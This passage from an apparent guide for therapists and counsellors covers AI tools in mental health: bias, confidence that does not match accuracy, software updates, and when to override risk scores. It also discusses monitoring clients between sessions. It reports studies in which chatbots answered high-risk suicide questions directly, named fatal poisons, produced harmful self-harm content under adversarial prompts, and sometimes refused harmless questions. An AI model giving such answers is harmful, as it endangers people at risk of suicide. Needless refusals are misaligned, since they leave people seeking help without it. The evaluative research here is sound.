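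*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, warns that transcription errors may make notes less accurate for speakers from underrepresented groups. Lopez and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models repeated false beliefs about race and medicine and changed their care recommendations depending on patients' social background. There is little evidence on this in mental health. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found that none had compared chatbots' performance across cultures.

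A clinician can test a chatbot for bias by entering the same invented case twice and changing only the client's race or background. If the advice changes for no clinical reason, she has found a problem, but unchanged advice does not rule out bias, because one comparison can easily miss it. Irrelevant details do affect these systems. When Wu and colleagues changed their cases in ways that should not have altered the advice, every model did worse.

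### Clients unlike those in the training data

A model learns patterns from the people in its training data, and those patterns may not hold for other people. This problem can also affect systems that monitor clients through their phones. Tools clinicians use for notes and risk ratings have done poorly with several groups, although the studies that found this don't prove that the training data was the reason.

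Elbarbary and colleagues describe a study in which three chatbots rated the suicide risk of US veterans. Compared with mental health professionals, the chatbots underrated the risk in the most acute cases and overrated it in the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran, so its recommendations were useless for deciding who needed a bed. The quality of an AI tool's work can also vary with the patient's age. The emergency medicine review describes a comparison of AI and human scribes across 710 visits. Their notes were of similar quality for adults, but the AI's notes were worse for children.

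In *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*, a model read 100 conversations from a German crisis line for young people and caught 38% to 44% of the high-risk cases, depending on the prompt. The published version of the study, *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, identifies the model as Mixtral, an older open model. The researchers didn't test it on English-speaking adults for comparison, so we can't separate the effects of the language, the users' age and the weak model.

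Clinicians or their managers can ask the vendor for the tool's sensitivity and specificity among people similar to their clients in age, language and type of service. If the vendor has no such figures, the clinic could run the tool on old cases with known outcomes. A few dozen cases won't give precise rates, but they might reveal a large fault, such as recommending hospital for everyone.

### Confidence that does not match accuracy

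A chatbot may write "this presentation is consistent with bipolar II disorder" in the same confident tone whether the case is clear or the answer is a guess. The tone comes from the style of clinical writing, not from how often similar statements were right. Wu and colleagues point out that models cannot reliably indicate their uncertainty, yet developers expect physicians to review every answer.

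AI tools are particularly weak at judging how severe a risk is. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* concludes that models can detect risks related to suicide, partner violence and substance misuse, but that their severity ratings still need careful calibration. Severity is harder to judge than the presence of risk, and more useful to a counsellor, who often knows that some risk exists and needs to know how urgent it is.

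Asking a model the same question several times roughly indicates how stable its answer is. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of 20 attempts, the share of potentially fatal suggestions it passed on fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, averaged across models. The filter kept 73.1% of the helpful suggestions. Asking 20 times is impractical for a clinician, but two or three attempts in separate chats may reveal an unstable answer. A stable answer can still be wrong, since GPT-4o consistently repeated nearly 30% of the potentially fatal suggestions.

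### Changes after a software update

A therapist may try out a chatbot in spring, find its responses careful and suggest it to clients for practice between sessions. By autumn, the developer may have replaced the model behind the chatbot without changing its name, and the new model may respond differently to questions about suicide.

A 2025 study by McBain and colleagues is the starting point for measuring such changes. Elbarbary and colleagues consider it the most robust evidence so far on how chatbots' assessment of suicide risk compares with clinicians'. The researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide, and psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated the risk that an answer could help someone attempt it. The researchers put each question 100 times to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly. All three declined every question rated very high risk,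 and ChatGPT and Claude answered every question rated very low risk.

Between those extremes, the chatbots did not distinguish levels of risk. *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time and low-risk ones 73% of the time. ChatGPT and Claude gave direct answers about which poison is most often fatal, while Gemini did not answer when asked which US state has the highest suicide rate. A direct answer isn't always harmful, and refusing a harmless question could put off someone working up to asking for help. The study used single questions, whereas a client in distress might approach the subject over a long conversation.

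*Beyond Simulations*, a preprint by Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), tested three later versions of OpenAI's model with the same 30 questions and with prompts designed to draw out harmful content.

| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers to high-risk suicide questions | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Direct answers to very-high-risk suicide questions | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
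| Harmful responses about self-harm or suicide | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Harmful responses about eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Harmful responses about substance use | 31% | 54% | 45% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on every measure, and GPT-5.2 recovered only part of the loss on most of them. There were five high-risk questions and six very-high-risk ones, and one question caused most of the rise to 13.7%. Four of the six authors work for the maker of a competing chatbot, which gives them a reason to make OpenAI's models look bad but less reason to favour one version over another.

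A clinic can keep about ten invented cases with the answers it would accept, and run the cases through the tool again whenever the software changes. It can also ask the vendor to announce updates, since users can't always see when one has happened.

### Where AI does as well as clinicians or better

Clinicians have weaknesses too, and the models do better on some tasks. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (Wislocki, Sami and colleagues, 2025) examines trauma-related diagnostic overshadowing, a mistake in which a clinician gives a client's trauma too much weight in diagnosis. The client may then receive treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) when the real problem is something else.

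The comparison included 232 mental health professionals, most of them clinical psychologists or social workers. Each read two short descriptions, one of a client with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and one of a client with a substance use disorder. One of the two clients had also been through a car accident or a sexual assault, always after the main symptoms had begun. Neither description supported a diagnosis of PTSD. Four models answered the same questions 20 times for each version of the materials.

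When they had to choose one diagnosis and one treatment, the models were significantly more accurate than the professionals on the OCD case, and on the substance use case when it involved sexual assault. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chose correctly every time, but Llama chose PTSD in the OCD case 37.5% of the time, and only when the client had been sexually assaulted.

The models showed some of the bias. On a scale from 1 to 7, ChatGPT rated the likelihood of PTSD in the OCD case at 1.00 without trauma, 3.33 after an accident and 5.13 after a sexual assault. Some increase may be reasonable because trauma makes PTSD more likely, but a rating above the midpoint is hard to justify when the description doesn't support the diagnosis. A chatbot's second suggested diagnosis could mislead a therapist even when its first is right.

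The result applies more narrowly than the number of participants might suggest, because there were only two basic cases and asking a model about the same text 20 times doesn't test it on 20 clients. The descriptions also contained everything needed for the correct diagnosis, whereas in practice a social worker has to find out when the compulsions began, and a client may not want to talk about them. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

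Some models have also done well at judging replies to suicidal clients. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test in which respondents rate possible replies, and lower scores mean closer agreement with experts. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports that Claude scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals. ChatGPT scored 45.7, about level with counsellors who had a master's degree, and Gemini scored 54.5, about level with untrained school staff. All three rated replies as more appropriate than the experts did. A model that does well on this test could still give a bad reply itself, such as directly answering a question about poisons.

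The strongest evidence that AI can help clinicians comes from the randomised part of the study by Wu and colleagues. They asked 101 US physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine to write management plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians' plans scored higher when they had access to AI, whether through GPT-5.4 or tools of their own choice, but still scored lower than plans leading models produced without physicians.

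Many physicians made little use of the help. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it fewer than two messages per case on average, and they often left good suggestions out of their plans. Adding everything it suggested would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's own, so this is another case of under-reliance. The findings concern written plans, which another AI system graded, not patient outcomes. Language models also drafted the options on the scoring list, which could have favoured AI, although physicians reviewed every option and specialists rated them.

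There is no comparable trial of therapists. They might gain as much from a second opinion, especially on questions with a known answer, such as which treatment has good evidence for OCD. It's less clear how researchers would score a plan for a couple who can't decide whether to separate.

### Why the list dates, and what a better model cannot fix

A course that teaches a fixed list of AI weaknesses will soon include some that developers have fixed and miss some that they have introduced. A clinician who learned in 2024 that chatbots give in to their users would have been right about GPT-4o but too pessimistic about Gemini 3 Pro. Some tests have also become too easy to be informative. GPT-4 had scored 89% on a test made up of requests for plainly dangerous help, but when Stamatis and colleagues reran it, every GPT-5 version scored close to 100%. Still, clinicians can't assume that each release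 is safer, as GPT-5.1 shows. The causes of these failures and the ways to check for them should stay relevant longer than the error rates.

Other limits come from missing information, and a stronger model won't remove them. To recognize these limits, a clinician can imagine giving the same material to an excellent colleague who has never met the client. If the colleague would have caught the error, a better model might too. She would probably notice that a plan for ADHD ignores the client's drinking, if the notes mentioned it. But she couldn't tell from a transcript that the client looked at the floor before he said he was fine.

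More information helps in such cases, and some of these gaps are closing. A tool that analyses sound might pick up a long silence, and one with access to past records might find the earlier overdose. But each addition requires the clinic to collect more sensitive data about the client, and the tool may misread that data. Some facts are not in any record. If a woman's violent partner drives her to every appointment and sits beside her, she may say that things are fine at home, and even an accurate transcript will contain nothing more about it. The counsellor might learn more by asking to see her alone.

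## How to decide when to override an AI suggestion

A counsellor who sees a client alone may learn something that no record contains, and that can be a good reason to override an AI suggestion. People also override on a hunch, or because of a fact the tool already uses. Studies of risk scores suggest that overriding for these weaker reasons usually makes predictions worse. Most of the studies come from probation services, but one followed child welfare workers, whose job is close to social work.

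### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people or formulas predict behaviour better. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts of a case in their head, sometimes after talking with colleagues, while in statistical prediction a formula combines the facts the same way every time. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), Paul Meehl put this question at the centre of applied psychology. His 1954 book covered between 16 and 20 comparisons of the two methods. The formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one.

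Later studies mostly found the same. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula was almost always at least as accurate as the clinician across 136 studies. In a later preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that the clinician's method was more accurate in no more than 5% of them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in many comparisons the two methods were about equally accurate.

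Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners and found 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the most rigorous studies, the statistical method was 13% more accurate. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) reports that Ægisdóttir and colleagues argued that ignoring the better method could be unethical.

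The formula probably does better partly because it is consistent. A tired therapist may give a missed appointment more weight on Friday than she did on Monday, while a formula gives it the same weight both days. The formula's weights also come from cases with known outcomes, whereas therapists often never learn how their cases turned out. These advantages are in combining facts, but someone still has to gather them, because a formula can't account for a client's drinking if nobody has asked about it.

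These results come from fixed formulas that researchers had compared with real outcomes, so they shouldn't be applied to every AI tool. A chatbot that describes a client as "low risk" may give a different answer on the next attempt, and often nobody has checked its answers against what happened to clients. The research therefore supports taking a well-tested risk score seriously but gives little reason to defer to a chatbot.

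Meehl accepted that a clinician should sometimes overrule a good formula. In his best-known example, retold in the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, a formula predicts that a man will very probably go to the cinema, but the person reading the prediction knows that the man has just broken his leg. The formula has no information about the leg, so it makes sense to ignore the prediction.

The broken leg is an unusually good reason to override the formula. It certainly happened, it almost settles whether the man will go out, and the formula didn't include it. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have evidence this clear. Take the client who told his counsellor that he had been counting his tablets, after a program had labelled him low risk. She is sure of what he said, and the label doesn't take it into account. But many people who say such things never attempt suicide, so his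 remark is weaker evidence than a broken leg, and she has to weigh it against the label.

### What happens when professionals override risk scores

Many probation services score people's risk of reoffending and let staff change the resulting risk level. In *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, Guay and Parent (2018) studied 3,646 people in Canada who were on probation or had left custody. Staff changed the level for 237 of them. According to Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, the new levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Guay and Parent also found that raising a level had different results from lowering it, so the two are worth examining separately. Their study had few overrides, but larger studies had similar results.

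| Study | People assessed | Share overridden | Direction | Prediction after the overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 in Canada | 6.5% | 61% lowered | Worse among people with overrides |
| Orton and colleagues | 40,539 in Ontario | 15.4% | 94.1% raised | Generally worse |
| Cohen and colleagues | 259,571 under US federal supervision | 10.6% | Nearly all raised | Worse among people with overrides |

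Cohen and colleagues measured how well the risk levels predicted rearrest with a statistic called the area under the curve (AUC). If we randomly pick one person whom police rearrested within two years and one whom they didn't, the AUC is the probability that the first person had the higher risk level, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. Among the 27,480 people with overrides, the original levels scored 0.67 and the changed levels 0.56.

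Much of that fall came from a policy that let officers raise the level of anyone convicted of a sex offence. Officers put 93% of the people overridden under this policy into the highest category, so the new levels could barely distinguish between them (AUC 0.51). This result reflects the policy more than officers' judgement. The 13,228 discretionary overrides, in which an officer made a decision about one person for other reasons, are a better test of that judgement. They lowered the AUC from 0.67 to 0.63, a much smaller loss.

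The officers' reasons may help explain that loss. The most common was substance abuse, given for about a quarter of the discretionary overrides with a recorded reason. Officers cited criminal history for another 9.6%. The tool already included both, so an officer who raised someone's level because of drug use was probably counting the drug use twice. Federal rules required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for these overrides, but evidently neither prevented this.

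The study may make the officers look worse than they were. A person whose level goes up gets closer supervision, and if that stops him reoffending, the officer's decision will look like a false alarm. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the old levels and the new ones. But these were the same people sorted in two ways, so the rate had to be the same. We can't tell from the data how much closer supervision helped. Still, there is no sign in three studies from two countries that overrides improved the predictions.

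Some agencies may want a rule about how often staff should override. The Government of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* cites a proposed standard in which 5% to 15% of final assessments differ from the score, half of them higher and half lower. The standard could help a manager notice a team that only raises risk levels, but it would be a poor target for individual staff because the right number of overrides depends on how well the tool works for their clients.

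Overrides worked better among the call workers in Allegheny County, who decide which reports of possible child maltreatment need an investigation. Their tool scores each report from 1 to 20 and labels some high-scoring reports "mandatory", but a worker can still decline to investigate one if a supervisor agrees. A software fault turned some of the tool's inputs into zeros, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared workers' decisions on 11,802 reports with both the displayed scores and the correct ones.

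The workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent nearly 60% of the underscored reports for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. After investigating, the agency accepted more than half of these underscored cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. So the workers seem to have recognized families who needed help, rather than simply ignoring the tool.

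The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all reports labeled "mandatory" for investigation, and 57% of those labeled that way by mistake. Below the highest scores, they treated overscored reports much like correctly scored ones. Caution may partly explain this, since skipping an investigation could leave a child in danger.

Several things may explain why these workers did better than the probation officers. They had listened to the call, and they could open the records the tool used and see the correct values of inputs it had got wrong. They also had information about each family that the score lacked, whereas many of the officers' reasons for overriding were already part of the score they were given. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to screen calls before the tool arrived, and they ask whether people hired later would do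 as well. The study looked back at existing records, so it can't show which of these things mattered most.

The two kinds of study also measured success differently. The probation studies checked whether people reoffended. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly checked whether workers' decisions matched the corrected score, which could be wrong about a particular child. The agency's decision to offer services is a better check, but the same information may have influenced both the investigators and the call workers.

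The probation research supports leaving a tested score alone when the score already accounts for the reason for changing it. The Allegheny research supports letting staff see the underlying records and giving them the authority to disagree. Neither included therapists, so neither shows how well therapists override AI suggestions.

### When the risk is high enough to act

Even with a perfect estimate, a clinician still has to decide what to do. Two counsellors might agree that a client has an 8% chance of a crisis this week, yet one might ring him while the other waits, perhaps because they disagree about how bad an unnecessary call would be. Similarly, in medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that doctors and prediction rules probably differ because they use different thresholds for a positive diagnosis. Which one is preferable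 depends on the benefits of correct positives and the harms of false ones.

A simple rule makes the threshold explicit. Let p be the probability that the client needs the action, B the benefit of acting when the client needs it, and C the cost of acting when the client doesn't. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. It is worth acting when the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when:

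p > C ÷ (B + C)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%. The figures here and in the examples below are illustrations, and no one has measured them for real clients. Benefits and harms are also hard to put on one scale, particularly when one of them is a death. But a clinician can often say whether missing a client in need would be twice as bad as troubling one who is fine, or a hundred times as bad.

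Each action has its own threshold. A phone call does the client little harm. If its benefit is 99 times its harm, the threshold is 1%. Someone admitted to hospital against his wishes can lose his job and his trust in the service. If the benefit of admission is only twice the harm, the threshold is 33%. On invented figures, the client who had been counting his tablets had a risk of about 7% even after the reassuring label. That is enough for a phone call but not, on these assumptions, for an admission. What he says on the call might then change the estimate a great deal.

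Keeping the estimate separate from the threshold for acting would also avoid a problem with upward overrides. Suppose an officer thinks a man is unlikely to reoffend but raises his risk level anyway, because a serious offence would be terrible. That is a good reason to act at a lower probability, but it doesn't make the man more likely to reoffend. The next person to read the file will think he is likely to, and might add more caution. It would be clearer to leave the risk level alone and write down why the man needs closer supervision.

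### Adding new evidence to the estimate

The stronger a new piece of evidence is, the more a clinician should change the estimate. The usual measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the evidence is among people who need the action divided by how common it is among people who don't. If 40% of clients in danger would make a certain remark and 4% of other clients would, the remark has a likelihood ratio of 10.

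The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. Suppose the threshold for a same-day appointment is 10%, and a tool estimates a client's need at 2%. On that estimate alone, the counsellor would wait. Then the client makes a remark with a likelihood ratio of 10. The original odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.020. Multiplying by 10 gives new odds of 0.204, or a probability of about 17%. This is above the threshold, so the counsellor should override the tool and see the client that day.

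Now suppose the tool estimates another client's need at 30%, but he jokes with the receptionist and seems well. The counsellor gives her impression a likelihood ratio of 0.5, meaning that it is half as common among clients who need help as among those who don't. The odds fall from 0.43 to 0.21, and the probability falls to about 18%. That is still above 10%, so she should not override the tool and should see him today as well.

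Nobody will know these ratios exactly, but it is easier to work out how strong the evidence would have to be. In the first case, any ratio above about 5.4 would take the estimate past 10%. In the second, the ratio would have to be below about 0.26, which means the reassuring sign must be nearly four times as common among clients who are fine as among those who need help. A cheerful manner probably isn't that informative, because people in trouble often pretend to be cheerful. The counsellor can check her guess by trying to remember clients who gave the same impression and turned out to be in danger.

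The calculation works only if the first estimate is calibrated, which means that about 2 in 100 of the people with an estimate of 2% need help. If the tool's estimates are too low for clients like hers and the true figure is 6%, the same remark would raise it to 39%. If the true figure is 0.5%, the remark would raise it to only 5%, and the client could wait. A label such as "low risk" doesn't give her a starting number unless she can find out what percentage of people with that label went on to have the outcome.

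The evidence also has to be something the tool hasn't already used. Suppose the tool's estimate of 10% for a client already takes account of his overdose last year. If the counsellor treats the overdose as new evidence with a ratio of 5, she'll count it twice and wrongly raise the estimate to 36%. The federal officers seem to have made this mistake with substance abuse. Often the overlap is only partial. A client who tells her he feels hopeless may have already ticked that answer on a questionnaire, so hearing him say it adds less than it otherwise would. If she can't see what went into the score, she can at least check when the program calculated it, because the score can't include anything that happened later.

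### Whether the clinician and the AI make the same mistakes

A draft diagnosis or suggested treatment usually comes without a probability to multiply. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose a framework that fits these cases better. It bases the clinician's response on whether the human or the AI is more accurate at the task and whether they make different errors.

A clinician deciding when to override an AI needs to consider which questions each of them gets wrong, as well as how many. Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the clinician gets 80 right. If she also makes all ten of the AI's errors, they disagree on ten questions and the AI is right every time, so overriding it can only make things worse. If they never make the same error, they disagree on 30 questions, and the AI is right about 20 of them and she is right about ten. Without further information she should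 still go with the AI, but if she could settle each disagreement by asking the client or a colleague, they could get all 100 questions right.

If the clinician is more accurate than the AI and both make the same mistakes, she can ignore the AI for that task. If they make different mistakes, a disagreement is worth a second look, although she will usually keep her own answer.

Agreement is also less reassuring when the clinician and the tool share mistakes. In the first version of the example, they agree on 90 questions and are both wrong on ten of those. In the second, they agree on 70 and are right on all of them. A clinician can create shared mistakes without noticing, for example by telling a chatbot her theory before asking for its view. The same can happen if she and the tool both rely on a referral letter that leaves out the client's drinking.

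For most tasks in therapy, no one knows whether the therapist or the AI is more accurate. When Wislocki and colleagues gave professionals and language models the same written cases, the models were often better at choosing the main diagnosis and a treatment. This result suggests that a therapist should have a specific reason before she rejects a model's answer to a similar written question. It is not much help when she has information the model lacks, such as having seen a client look at the floor before he answered, because she and the model are then likely to make different errors.

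Some medical writers now doubt that human review always helps. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' summary of an article in the medical journal JAMA, warns that a physician's supervision may sometimes make an AI's answers less accurate, partly because clinicians can be poor judges of when to trust a model. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in BMJ Digital Health & AI, makes a similar point about complex reasoning tasks, but adds that tests of such tasks don't cover all of clinical practice and that many participants had never used advanced AI before.

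People also disagree about what counts as success. *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, a summary of another article by Rodman and Zwaan, suggests asking whether a clinician and an AI together do better than the clinician alone. This is a sensible test of whether a clinic should use the tool, but it doesn't show whether the clinician's overrides help. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, physicians wrote better plans with AI than without it, but leading models alone scored higher still. To judge the overrides, a clinic would have to compare the final decisions with what would have happened if staff had accepted every suggestion.

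### Questions to ask before an override

A clinician won't do these calculations during a session, but she can ask herself a few questions that follow from them. No study has yet tested these questions as a set.

- **What do I know that the tool didn't have?** A remark the client made after the program calculated the score is new. An answer on his intake questionnaire probably isn't.
- **How strong is this evidence?** If many clients who are fine would say or do the same thing, it shouldn't change the decision much.
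- **How often is the tool right about clients like this one, and how often am I?** If nobody knows, a disagreement is a reason to look for more information.
- **What happens if I act and the client didn't need it? What happens if I don't act and he did?** The answers may be different for a phone call and a hospital admission.
- **Can I find out more first?** One direct question to the client may be worth more than any amount of thought about the score. Waiting has its own risks if he is about to go home.
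- **Would I have checked this carefully if the tool had agreed with me?** If not, she may be looking for reasons to keep her first opinion.

She can ask the same questions before she accepts a suggestion. Otherwise she would examine only the suggestions she dislikes and would accept a wrong one that matched her own view.

### Recording the reasons

A short record lets a supervisor or colleague follow the decision and the clinician find out later whether she was right. Whether the record also protects her from a complaint depends on local law. Software can fill in some of the record. In *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025), a test program for AI-assisted mental health diagnosis, simulated psychologists accept the AI's rating, raise it, lower it or defer the decision. The program logs the AI's rating, the action, the final rating and the time. These entries would show how often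 a clinician overrides the AI, but not why.

Asking clinicians to justify overrides could discourage them from correcting the AI when it is wrong. In the simulations, adding a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's ratings by 23%. This is weak evidence about how people behave, because no real psychologists took part and the program's own rules turned some of the less likely overrides into acceptances. But a busy therapist might accept a doubtful suggestion because she would have to fill in a form to reject it. Asking for reasons can still help when the computer is right. Cenacchi and colleagues also cite research in which inappropriate prescribing fell when clinicians had to justify their overrides briefly. A clinic could keep the form to a few lines and also ask for a reason when someone accepts a high-stakes suggestion.

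The federal officers wrote justifications and still cited facts that were already in the score, so the form should ask directly whether the score already includes the reasons given. It should also have space to record what happened afterwards. A team that reviews its records every few months might find that most of its overrides rest on one kind of evidence, or that it almost never lowers a risk level. One good outcome proves little, because a client who comes to no harm may have been safe all along or may have been helped by the decision.

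The counsellor's record for the client who had been counting his tablets might look like this. The details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI suggestion | "Low risk", calculated at 2:50 pm from his history and today's questionnaire |
| Decision | Overrode the label. Rang him at 5:15 pm and asked directly about suicide |
| Reason | Near the end of the session he said his family would manage better without him and that he had been counting his tablets |
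| Was this already in the score? | No. He said it after the program had calculated the label, and the questionnaire doesn't ask about access to tablets |
| Cost of a needless call | Some embarrassment, and ten minutes of his evening |
| Cost of wrongly doing nothing | He could attempt suicide tonight without a safety plan |
| What remains uncertain | Whether he intends to take the tablets, and whether anyone is at home with him |
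| Result of the call | He has thought about an overdose but says he doesn't plan to take one tonight. His sister is with him and has agreed to keep the tablets. Safety plan made with both of them |
| Next review | Discuss with supervisor this evening. Ring him again at 9 am tomorrow |
| Later outcome | To complete at the next session |

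## Monitoring patients between sessions

The counsellor learned that her client had been counting his tablets because he mentioned it before he left. If he had started two days later, she might not have known until the next appointment. Monitoring systems are meant to tell clinicians sooner. They collect information from patients between appointments, or just before one, and alert a clinician when someone seems to be getting worse. The clinician needs to know how often the alerts are right, what it means when no alert comes, and who will respond to one at eleven on a Friday night.

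### From data to an alert

The best-studied input is a questionnaire. *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) describes one, the OQ-45, which has 45 questions about the patient's symptoms, relationships and ability to manage at work or at home over the past week. Patients fill it in before each session, which takes about five minutes. Scores range from 0 to 180, with higher scores meaning more distress. US outpatients average about 81 and people who aren't in treatment about 45. A change of 14 points or more is too large to attribute to ordinary fluctuation in the answers.

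A weekly questionnaire can miss a mood that drops every evening and recovers by morning. Ecological momentary assessment uses brief phone surveys several times a day to catch such changes. *To Use or Not to Use* (Hall, Lappenbusch and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews to explore how therapists experienced feedback from these surveys, collected before treatment began.

Passive sensing takes no effort from the patient because the phone or watch collects the data. Cavalera and colleagues call this digital phenotyping, and their definition rules out using it alone to diagnose someone or choose a treatment. Some apps also include a chatbot, and a program can search the patient's messages for signs of danger, but this is difficult. The older model that screened conversations from a German crisis line missed more than half of the high-risk ones.

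The system then needs something to compare the data with, such as the progress of similar patients. In an invented example, a client starts therapy with a score of 85. Most past clients who started there had dropped to the low 70s by the fifth session, and very few were above 90. If this client scores 95 at session five, the program marks him as "off track". He may still recover, but he is doing worse than nearly everyone who started with the same score.

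The other option is to compare the patient with his own past:

distance from usual = (today's value − the patient's average) ÷ the patient's usual day-to-day variation

If a patient normally sleeps seven hours, give or take half an hour, a five-hour night is two hours below his average, or four times his usual variation. A system with a threshold of three times the usual variation would send an alert. Comparing patients with their own averages suits people with unusual habits, such as a night-shift nurse who would look ill next to the average patient. But it can't detect a problem that was there from the start. If a man was already depressed and hardly leaving his flat when the app began recording, his baseline will include staying indoors, and the system won't send an alert while he continues to do so.

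Checking patients more often also produces more false alarms. Suppose an app checks five measures every day, or 35 a week, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the errors were independent, about 30% of patients who are well would set off at least one false alert each week. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a vendor who quotes an error rate per check makes the tool sound better than it will seem to the person reading the alerts.

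### Why services monitor

*Motives of Therapists for Using Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM)* (Azizian Kia, Wittkampf et al., 2024) cites estimates that 5% to 14% of clients get worse during therapy. Therapists are bad at telling which ones. The best-known evidence for this comes from *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert et al., 2005). According to Lambert's later account, 40 therapists, half of them trainees, predicted after each session for three weeks whether the client would finish treatment worse off than at the start. They knew that about 8% of clients probably would.

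Of 550 clients, 40 got worse. The therapists predicted this for only three clients and were right about one. A trainee made the correct prediction, and the experienced therapists, who averaged ten years in practice after their doctorates, identified none of the clients who got worse. Because the therapists as a group expected almost no one to get worse, 509 of their 550 predictions were still right.

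A formula that used the clients' questionnaire scores did far better. Lambert writes that it identified 36 of the 40. In the abstract of the original study, the figures are 100% by the end of treatment and 85% by the third session. The 85% figure is more useful because a warning at the last session comes too late.

The formula had an advantage because a change in OQ-45 scores defined who had got worse, and the formula used earlier scores that the therapists could not see. The results also don't show how many clients the formula wrongly flagged. Even so, one out of 40 is a very poor result for therapists who were trying. Lambert suggests several reasons, including that clients hide their negative reactions during sessions and that therapists have good cause to be optimistic in a job where so much is out of their control.

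Lambert reports a pooled analysis of six studies from his own laboratory. Among off-track clients whose therapists received no feedback, 20.1% deteriorated, 22.3% had a good outcome, and about 58% did neither. The off-track alert was therefore right about one time in five as a prediction that the client would get worse, but nearly four times in five as a sign that therapy wasn't working. A therapist who dismisses an alert because most such clients don't deteriorate would overlook that most of them don't have a good outcome either.

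When therapists received alerts along with a tool for working out what was wrong, deterioration among off-track clients fell to 5.5%, and good outcomes rose to 55.5%. The effects are large, but five of the six studies came from one university counselling centre, two weren't randomised, and Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the system.

A broader analysis, *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients and found a much smaller effect. Treatment with feedback reduced symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations more than treatment without it, and by 0.17 for off-track patients. On the OQ-45, where outpatients' scores have a standard deviation of about 25, either effect would be roughly four points, well short of the 14 that count as a reliable change in one person. Feedback also reduced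 dropout slightly. If 20% of patients would drop out without feedback, the result implies that about 17% would with it.

*Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, a review of eleven meta-analyses, calls the effect of progress feedback small but robust. It reports that effects were larger in the United States than elsewhere, and that they ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 for off-track patients when the therapist had a problem-solving tool as well as the alert. The underlying studies vary in quality, and *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, a protocol for a new trial, says that their quality is often poor and that many are too small.

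The average benefit may be small partly because many therapists don't use the feedback. de Jong and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch trial in which only half of the therapists actively used the reports, and feedback helped only the patients of those who did. The active users may have been better therapists anyway. But *How measuring progress during therapy changes the work of therapists* (2025), the Center for Psychotherapy Research's summary of 47 qualitative studies, also concludes that the benefit depends on how therapists bring the results into sessions.

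### Predicting a relapse or crisis from phone data

Questionnaires record only what patients are willing to report when asked. Phone data could cover the days between questionnaires. Roca and colleagues write that models using such data have detected changes linked to mood episodes, relapse risk and deterioration, sometimes days before a conventional assessment would have. A few days' warning could be enough to bring an appointment forward.

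However, detecting a change in a study is easier than running a useful alert in a clinic, and a model's measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers test it. They may train it on the first two months of each participant's data and test it on the third, when it has already learned those people's habits. A harder test uses people whose data the model has never seen, and a still harder one uses patients from a different clinic. Accuracy on the first kind of test is weak evidence of how well the model will work for a new patient.

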